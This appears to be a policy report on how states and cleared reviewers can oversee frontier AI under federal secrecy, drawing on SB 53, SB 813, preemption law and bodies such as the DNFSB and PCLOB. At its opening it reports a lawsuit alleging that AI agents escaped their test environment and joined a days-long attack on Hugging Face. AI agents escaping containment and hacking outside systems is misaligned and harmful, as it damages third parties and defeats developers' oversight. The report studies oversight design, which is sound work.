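A state may struggle to get information even when nothing is classified. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a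 half days, after OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that they had escaped their test environment.

The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far broader than SB 53 and may suit the case better. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody is a critical safety incident only if it causes catastrophic damage or the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

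An attorney general could get classified originals only with federal consent. Some state officials hold clearances, mostly for homeland security work, but a federal agency would still have to agree that the attorney general needed to know. An official who received the documents this way could not use them in open court. If a state sued to get them, the federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which can keep evidence out of a case altogether. The Supreme Court recognized that privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

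States have lost a similar dispute before. In 2006, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed phone companies after news reports that they had given customers' calling records to the NSA. The Justice Department sued to stop the inquiry and also sued officials in several other states. A federal judge in California refused in 2007 to rule that the Constitution barred the states' inquiries. The next year, Congress prohibited states from investigating communication companies' alleged assistance to intelligence agencies, and in 2009 the same judge ended the state cases.

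The 2008 law still matters because it defines providers to include companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. An AI developer that runs a cloud service could argue that it is a provider. The law might then block a state from investigating how the developer helped the NSA, even if the facts were unclassified.

### What a cleared employee may tell the state

SB 53 protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract or policy to prevent the report. The act does not protect employees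 who tell a journalist. An engineer stationed at a military command might not qualify if risk assessment is not part of the job, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

State transparency laws do not release employees from the nondisclosure agreement that comes with a clearance, because that agreement is with the federal government. Cleared employees may tell the attorney general unclassified facts, such as that the company skipped a test its framework required before releasing a commercial model. They may not describe a failure seen on a classified network, even to support an otherwise lawful report.

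An employee who had seen such a failure might try to reproduce it on the commercial model with unclassified questions. Reporting the result could be lawful, but the employee would be wise to ask a security official first, because questions based on knowledge of a classified test might also be classified.

SB 53 can cover classified concerns because it protects reports to "a federal authority". An employee may take classified information to an inspector general who is authorized to receive it, and California law would then forbid the developer to retaliate. Federal law also protects defense contractors' employees who report a danger to public safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress, though different rules apply to intelligence work. State law cannot protect an employee's security clearance. If the government withdrew it, the employee would have to challenge the decision through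 federal procedures and might lose the job in the meantime.

The act may not protect employees who disclose unclassified contract information, because section 5(d) applies to the whole act, including its whistleblower protections. If a defense contract required a company to stop employees from discussing a project with any outsider, the company could argue that the contract overrides an employee's right to contact the attorney general. A court could reject that argument by finding that the term covers publicity and not confidential reports to law enforcement. Until a court does so, reporting to an inspector general is safer.

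Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. But an employee could not legally report classified facts through an ordinary internal hotline, and people on a small cleared project may find it hard to stay anonymous.

### SB 813 and the framework legislators could not read

Federal secrecy can also affect states while they are writing their laws. Becker (2026) describes this in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the federal testing framework. Becker represents part of Silicon Valley in the California State Senate and chairs its select committee on technology innovation.

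The declaration concerns SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that was then close to a final vote. The bill proposed a state commission on AI standards and a process for designating independent organizations to evaluate AI systems. Participation by developers would be voluntary. Legislators had worked on the bill in public. For instance, when consumer advocates objected to a provision linking certification to liability, lawmakers removed it and the advocates withdrew their opposition.

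Becker described three problems. Legislators could not decide whether the state's standards should adopt, complement or depart from the federal standards, because they could not read the federal standards. They had also been warned that federal law might override state AI laws, but did not know what the federal framework required. Becker could not tell constituents which rules governed the industry, or whether the government might again order a company to cut off its models, as it had ordered Anthropic to do.

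Becker had voted for the bill and was supporting one side in a lawsuit, but took no position on the merits of federal AI policy. The declaration does not identify any provision that lawmakers delayed, dropped or got wrong because of the secrecy. It is good evidence that they had to legislate without relevant information, but weaker evidence that the information would have changed the bill.

California enacted SB 813 despite the secrecy. The Senate passed it 31 to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), and Newsom signed it in September. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. In remarks reported by KION, Newsom also called for "robust, national regulations".

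Becker had warned that records released after the session would come too late for the votes but would still matter for carrying out the new law. In its October answer, the government withheld all of them. The people who choose evaluation standards under SB 813 must therefore work without those records, as the legislators who wrote the law did.

### Preemption and federal immunity

Preemption occurs when a valid federal law overrides a state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, or a state law can fail because nobody could obey both it and federal law. A state demand for classified information would fail for the second reason. Under section 5(e) of SB 53, the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

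A president generally cannot preempt a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. EPIC, a privacy group, has made this argument against every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That month, President Trump signed an executive order that IAPP described as seeking to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. Becker noted that the department had since intervened in a case against another state's AI law. Executive Order 14409 gives the government little basis for a similar challenge to SB 53, because the order's testing program is voluntary and a developer can take part while still publishing what California requires.

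Congress has so far declined to block state AI regulation. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on it. That November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a new attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without preemption.

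The most serious attempt in 2026 to preempt state AI laws was a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered it in June. For three years, states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably suspend most of SB 53. In exchange, developers would have to disclose catastrophic risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

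Outside reviewers might gain from such a trade if the audits were public and covered military versions, but could lose if the reports went only to federal agencies. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

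Even if Congress does nothing, the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or singling out its contractors for worse treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at a former nuclear weapons site to claim workers' compensation, because the law applied only to them. The same year, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not enforce its ban on private immigration detention against companies working for the federal government.

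SB 53 should mostly survive this test, since it applies to every frontier developer regardless of its customers. The riskiest part may be its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to put certain safeguards on every model and the Pentagon ordered a version without them, a state penalty would punish the company for supplying what the military ordered. New York and Illinois could have trouble with their registration rules, which forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement and paying a fee. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a license from a contractor building at an Air Force base. A state would have a better argument for requiring a simple filing than a license, but it still might not be able to keep a model off a military base over a missed filing.

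## How cleared review has worked in other fields

States cannot grant security clearances, so the public has to rely on reviewers cleared by federal agencies to examine the classified part of a model's record. Such reviewers have examined nuclear plants, surveillance programs and the CIA for decades. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether reviewers who accept secrecy stay independent and whether agencies change anything in response to their reviews.

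### Inspectors at nuclear weapons plants

During the Cold War, the government kept outside safety inspectors out of its nuclear weapons plants because it wanted to build weapons as fast as possible. Workers and neighboring communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). It oversees safety at about 100 Energy Department facilities and has a staff of about 110, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The president appoints the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

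The Board cannot make rules or impose fines. Its influence comes from a procedure set out in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section after it:

1. The Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft recommendation at least 30 days before the final one.
2. It then publishes the final recommendation and invites public comment.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and must publish the answer.
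4. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board reaffirms or revises it. The Secretary then makes a final decision and sends the reasons to Congress.
5. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

The duty to publish does not cover classified information. The Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information, and may deny it only to people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties. The U.S. Code also lets the Board issue subpoenas, station inspectors at the plants, and require reports from the Secretary. But the Board has no authority over the safety of the bombs themselves, and it cannot delay construction of a plant.

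The Department of Energy's *Board Recommendations* lists 63 recommendations since 1990. Three are still open, and 31 date from the first five years. The most recent, from January 2024, concerned Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had not analyzed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material went off a steep cliff. The department responded with a plan that October. Closed recommendations are good evidence of the board's influence, though nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

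The Board also publishes weekly reports on conditions at secret sites, and anyone can read them online. Its 14 resident inspectors produced 249 of these reports in fiscal 2025, according to DNFSB (2026).

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff how to deal with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That September the Board objected to four parts of the order (DNFSB, 2018). The order exempted facilities in the department's lower hazard categories. It defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers. It also dropped the wording that let the Board decide what access it needs, and it let officials withhold documents written before a decision. The Board's technical director said the order could cut the number of facilities open to the Board by about 70%, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor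 Vol. 22 No. 33*.

The Department of Energy replied that it would keep providing the information the Board needed and that federal rules had distinguished workers from the public since 1960.

Congress sided with the Board and in December 2019 amended the law to cover workers explicitly and to guarantee access regardless of a facility's hazard category. It also required the Board and the department to report to Congress twice a year on written requests that had been refused. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) later found that the original had restricted the Board in ways the law did not. The dispute lasted about two years, but the statute gave Congress and the auditors a clear standard for judging the order.

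The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum of three in January 2025 and has had one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO explained that after a year without a quorum, the Board can offer only nonbinding advice. It therefore can't use the procedure that requires the Secretary of Energy to respond.

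In July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported no denials of access (DNFSB, 2025). A year later, it reported eight in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). Officials had shut its staff out of regular safety calls and meetings about nuclear experiments in Nevada. They had also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The Board had been unable to review equipment that protects nuclear explosives there from stray electricity. In November, Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the Nevada dispute also involved operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work.

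The department said that some of the material was "pre-decisional" or internal, and that some concerned facilities outside the Board's authority. Only the second reason resembles one in the statute. Congress also barred the Board from publishing deliberative documents, a rule that would be largely pointless if the department could refuse to hand them over.

The Department of Energy (2026) reported that it supplied more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests. But those figures cover fiscal 2025, which ended before the denials began.

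The first denial on the Board's list came on January 28, 2026, about when the Board lost the power to issue formal recommendations. The timing may be a coincidence, since the department was also trying to speed up weapons production. In July the Board complained that it had not seen many draft safety directives. In August the department revised 46 operating directives and canceled four, according to a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter asks the department's inspector general to investigate.

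### The surveillance board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law entitles the board to classified records from executive agencies when it reviews counterterrorism programs, and requires it to publish as much of its reports as secrecy allows. Agencies have no deadline for responding to the board, but it must tell Congress when officials go ahead with a proposal it advised against.

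The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) did its best work after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In January 2014 it published a report on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Its members had used classified material to examine the successes the government claimed for the program, and found no case in which it had concretely affected the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. Congress ended it in 2015. A presidential review group and a federal appeals court had also criticized the program, so the PCLOB deserves only part of the credit.

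In July 2014 the PCLOB reported on Section 702, the law under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. It judged the core of the program lawful and valuable, after condemning a different program in its previous report. The two reports contained 22 recommendations, and in 2016 the PCLOB said the government had taken steps on every one. Its members had the same kind of access in both reviews and reached different conclusions, which is good evidence of independence.

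The PCLOB's main weakness has been empty seats. It had no members for several years, and the Federation of American Scientists noted then that for practical purposes it did not exist. Before the board lost its quorum again in 2017, its members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

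In January 2025 President Trump fired the three Democratic members and left one Republican, Beth Williams. A judge ruled two of the firings illegal that May, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but Williams was still the only member in April 2026. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended removal protections at independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026).

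The PCLOB still publishes reports. Rules it adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum, allow its staff to issue them without one. In April 2026 it released a staff report that supported the Section 702 powers. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told people not to be fooled by it. Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers* quotes Williams as saying that the work is still meaningful, while Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, says that the board cannot conduct business with fewer than three members.

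In 2023, a majority of three recommended requiring court approval to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. Williams dissented, so readers could compare the two sides. The 2026 report may be sound, but readers have only one side because all three members of that majority no longer serve.

### Outside lawyers in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps and other spying inside the United States, and usually hears only from the government. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 let the court call on amici curiae ("friends of the court"), outside lawyers who can hold security clearances. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) explains that the court must appoint one when a case raises a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds an appointment inappropriate.

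These lawyers see what the judge considers relevant and cannot publish their arguments themselves. The public learns about them mainly from declassified opinions and a yearly report. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Reports*, the report must name the lawyers appointed and include the text of any finding that an appointment was inappropriate.

The court rarely appoints outside lawyers. It appointed none in 2017, though that year's report described three matters in which it had considered doing so. emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018) argues that the government dropped those requests to avoid the review. If so, the prospect of an opponent changed outcomes even though the court appointed nobody. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance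 Courts for 2024*. Most applications concern particular targets and raise no new legal question, so the court would not need outside lawyers for all of them.

When the court does appoint them, they sometimes matter a great deal. In 2015 Amy Jeffress argued that the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans were unconstitutional. The judge disagreed but ordered the government to report certain searches to the court. In 2018, after hearing from Jeffress and others, another judge ruled that the FBI's search rules were inadequate, partly because agents did not have to record why they had searched for an American. The appeals court upheld part of that ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

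The worst failure came in a case with no outside lawyer. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. An outside lawyer might have missed these too, because the omitted facts were in the FBI's files, not in the papers before the court. This is a reason to let reviewers of frontier AI models examine a developer's logs instead of relying on its summary.

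### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate Intelligence Committee had more authority than any of these reviewers. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the committee fully informed, and the committee helps decide their budgets. Senate rules also let it ask the full Senate to vote on releasing classified information over the president's objection.

The Senate Intelligence Committee opened its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program in March 2009, after investigating the agency's destruction of interrogation videotapes (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2014). Its staff spent more than five years reviewing about 6.3 million pages of documents, at a cost of $40 million, KEYT reported.

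| Stage | Date | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Committee opens the study | March 2009 | |
| Committee approves the study | December 13, 2012 | More than 6,700 pages, all classified |
| Committee votes to seek declassification | April 3, 2014 | Findings and executive summary sent to the president |
| Public release | December 9, 2014 | 525-page summary, with redactions |

The public waited almost two years after the committee approved the study, and then got a document about 8% as long as the full report. The full report remains classified, according to Document Afterlives.

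The CIA was involved in nearly every stage of the Senate committee's review. Committee staff had to read the documents at a CIA-run site, on computers the agency provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of that system. The committee and the White House then argued for months over what to black out in the report. Democrats had little time left to release it because Republicans, who were less likely to favor release, were about to take control of the committee, according to Defense One's *Senate Releases Long-Awaited CIA Torture Report* (2014).

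The released summary still gave the public major findings, including that the harsh methods had not been an effective way to get accurate information and that the CIA had misled policymakers about how brutal the methods were. The study came too late to stop the program, which President Obama had ended in 2009, but it helped prevent its return. In 2015 Congress limited all agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual.

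Republicans on the committee took no part in the study, and six of the seven signed a dissent. People could read the dissent and the CIA's reply alongside the summary, but without the full report they could not check which side had described the evidence fairly.

### Four conditions for effective review

These reviewers did best when a statute set their access, when the agency they reviewed controlled neither their budget nor their jobs, when they could publish unclassified findings, and when the agency had to respond to them. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and no reviewer always had all of these conditions.

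The response to the 2018 order is the best evidence for putting access into law, because the Board could tell Congress that the department was breaking a statute, which is a stronger complaint than poor cooperation. But the Board has the same statute in 2026 and is still waiting for documents. A statute also needs someone to enforce it, and the Board is poorly placed to do so with one member and no quorum.

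Insecure tenure has been the most common weakness. Neither the Energy Department nor the NSA could dismiss its reviewers, but the president could leave seats empty, and in 2025 dismissed three reviewers at once. The tenure condition should therefore cover the whole executive branch. One solution is to put reviewers under Congress. The head of GAO, for example, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the Senate study shows that reviewers who work for Congress may still need the executive branch's consent to publish.

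The right to publish mattered most for the PCLOB, which could not order changes. Its 2014 finding on phone records was useful to Congress because members could quote it in open debate. The court's outside lawyers got results without that right because they advised a judge whom the government had to obey. A strong duty to answer can apparently make up for a weak right to publish, at least when a court imposes that duty.

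Nothing in these cases suggests that accepting a clearance made the reviewers timid. Their failures came mostly from vacant seats, refused requests and delays, all of which originated outside the review bodies. This is only partly reassuring, because the public would not be able to tell if a reviewer had softened a classified finding.

### How frontier models differ

The Board's procedure is far too slow for AI. Even if the Secretary accepts a formal recommendation and nobody asks for more time, the statutory periods add up to 30 + 45 + 90 + 365 = 530 days. The department could still be carrying out a recommendation about one model long after users had moved to a newer one.

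The resident inspectors are a better precedent. They work at the hazardous site, notice changes as they happen and publish weekly reports. An inspector at an AI developer could follow a model through training and report a new kind of deceptive behavior in it before the company had a finished product to submit for testing.

Private ownership makes access harder. Even at the government-owned weapons plants, the statute guarantees the Board access to a private contractor's information only as far as the contract provides or the contractor agrees. The Pentagon could write similar terms into its AI contracts to give cleared reviewers access to the military version of a model. Those terms could not give them access to a commercial model built for other customers, which would require a new statute or the developer's consent.

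Much of the necessary expertise is also outside government. The Board trains and keeps its own engineers, but an AI reviewer who left a laboratory for a permanent government job could quickly fall behind. The surveillance court instead names a group of private lawyers in advance and calls on them as needed, so they keep their ordinary work. A similar pool would suit AI researchers, except foreign nationals, who had no role in any of the four historical cases.

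AI also has one advantage. Nobody living near Pantex can test its equipment, but academics can test the public version of a model.

### How the AI arrangements score

The table covers the main arrangements for testing or auditing frontier models, most of which were not designed for classified material. Here, "reviewed body" means the developer or the agency that uses the model.

| Arrangement | Access fixed by statute | Budget and jobs outside the reviewed body's control | Right to publish | Duty to answer |
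|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's classified tests | No; developers volunteer | No; the NSA also uses the models | No | No |
| CAISI's testing agreements | No; by agreement | Partly; independent of developers but not of the administration | Partly; officials can pause its reports | No |
| Federal laboratories (proposed) | No; developers volunteer | Partly; independent of developers but not of sponsoring agencies | No | Partly; the NSA director gets a report but need not follow it |
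| Auditors at AAL-3 (proposed) | No; by agreement | Partly; lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company | Partly; summaries or redacted reports | Partly; an oversight body sees the full report |
| British AI Security Institute | No; by agreement | Yes; the British government funds it | Yes in practice, sometimes without naming the model | No |
| METR's team at Anthropic | No; Anthropic can end it | Partly; METR controls its own staff but depends on Anthropic for access | Yes; no company veto over conclusions | No |
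| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yes, except for classified material | No; the developer hires the auditor | Partly; the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Partly; the attorney general can act on the redacted copy |

No arrangement meets all four conditions, and only Illinois secures access by statute. The bodies best placed to see classified results are the least free to publish them. The British institute and METR's team do well on publication, but they have studied commercial models, so their reports give the public little information about versions on military networks.

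The duty to answer is the weakest feature of the arrangements compared here and would be among the easiest to improve. An agency could promise to reply publicly within 30 days to any unclassified finding from a cleared reviewer, and to say whether it had changed the model, restricted its use or done nothing. A president could order this without Congress, but that president or a later one could cancel the order. The Energy Department's unanswered letters show that even a duty written into law can fail, so the reviewer would also need to be free to announce a missed deadline.
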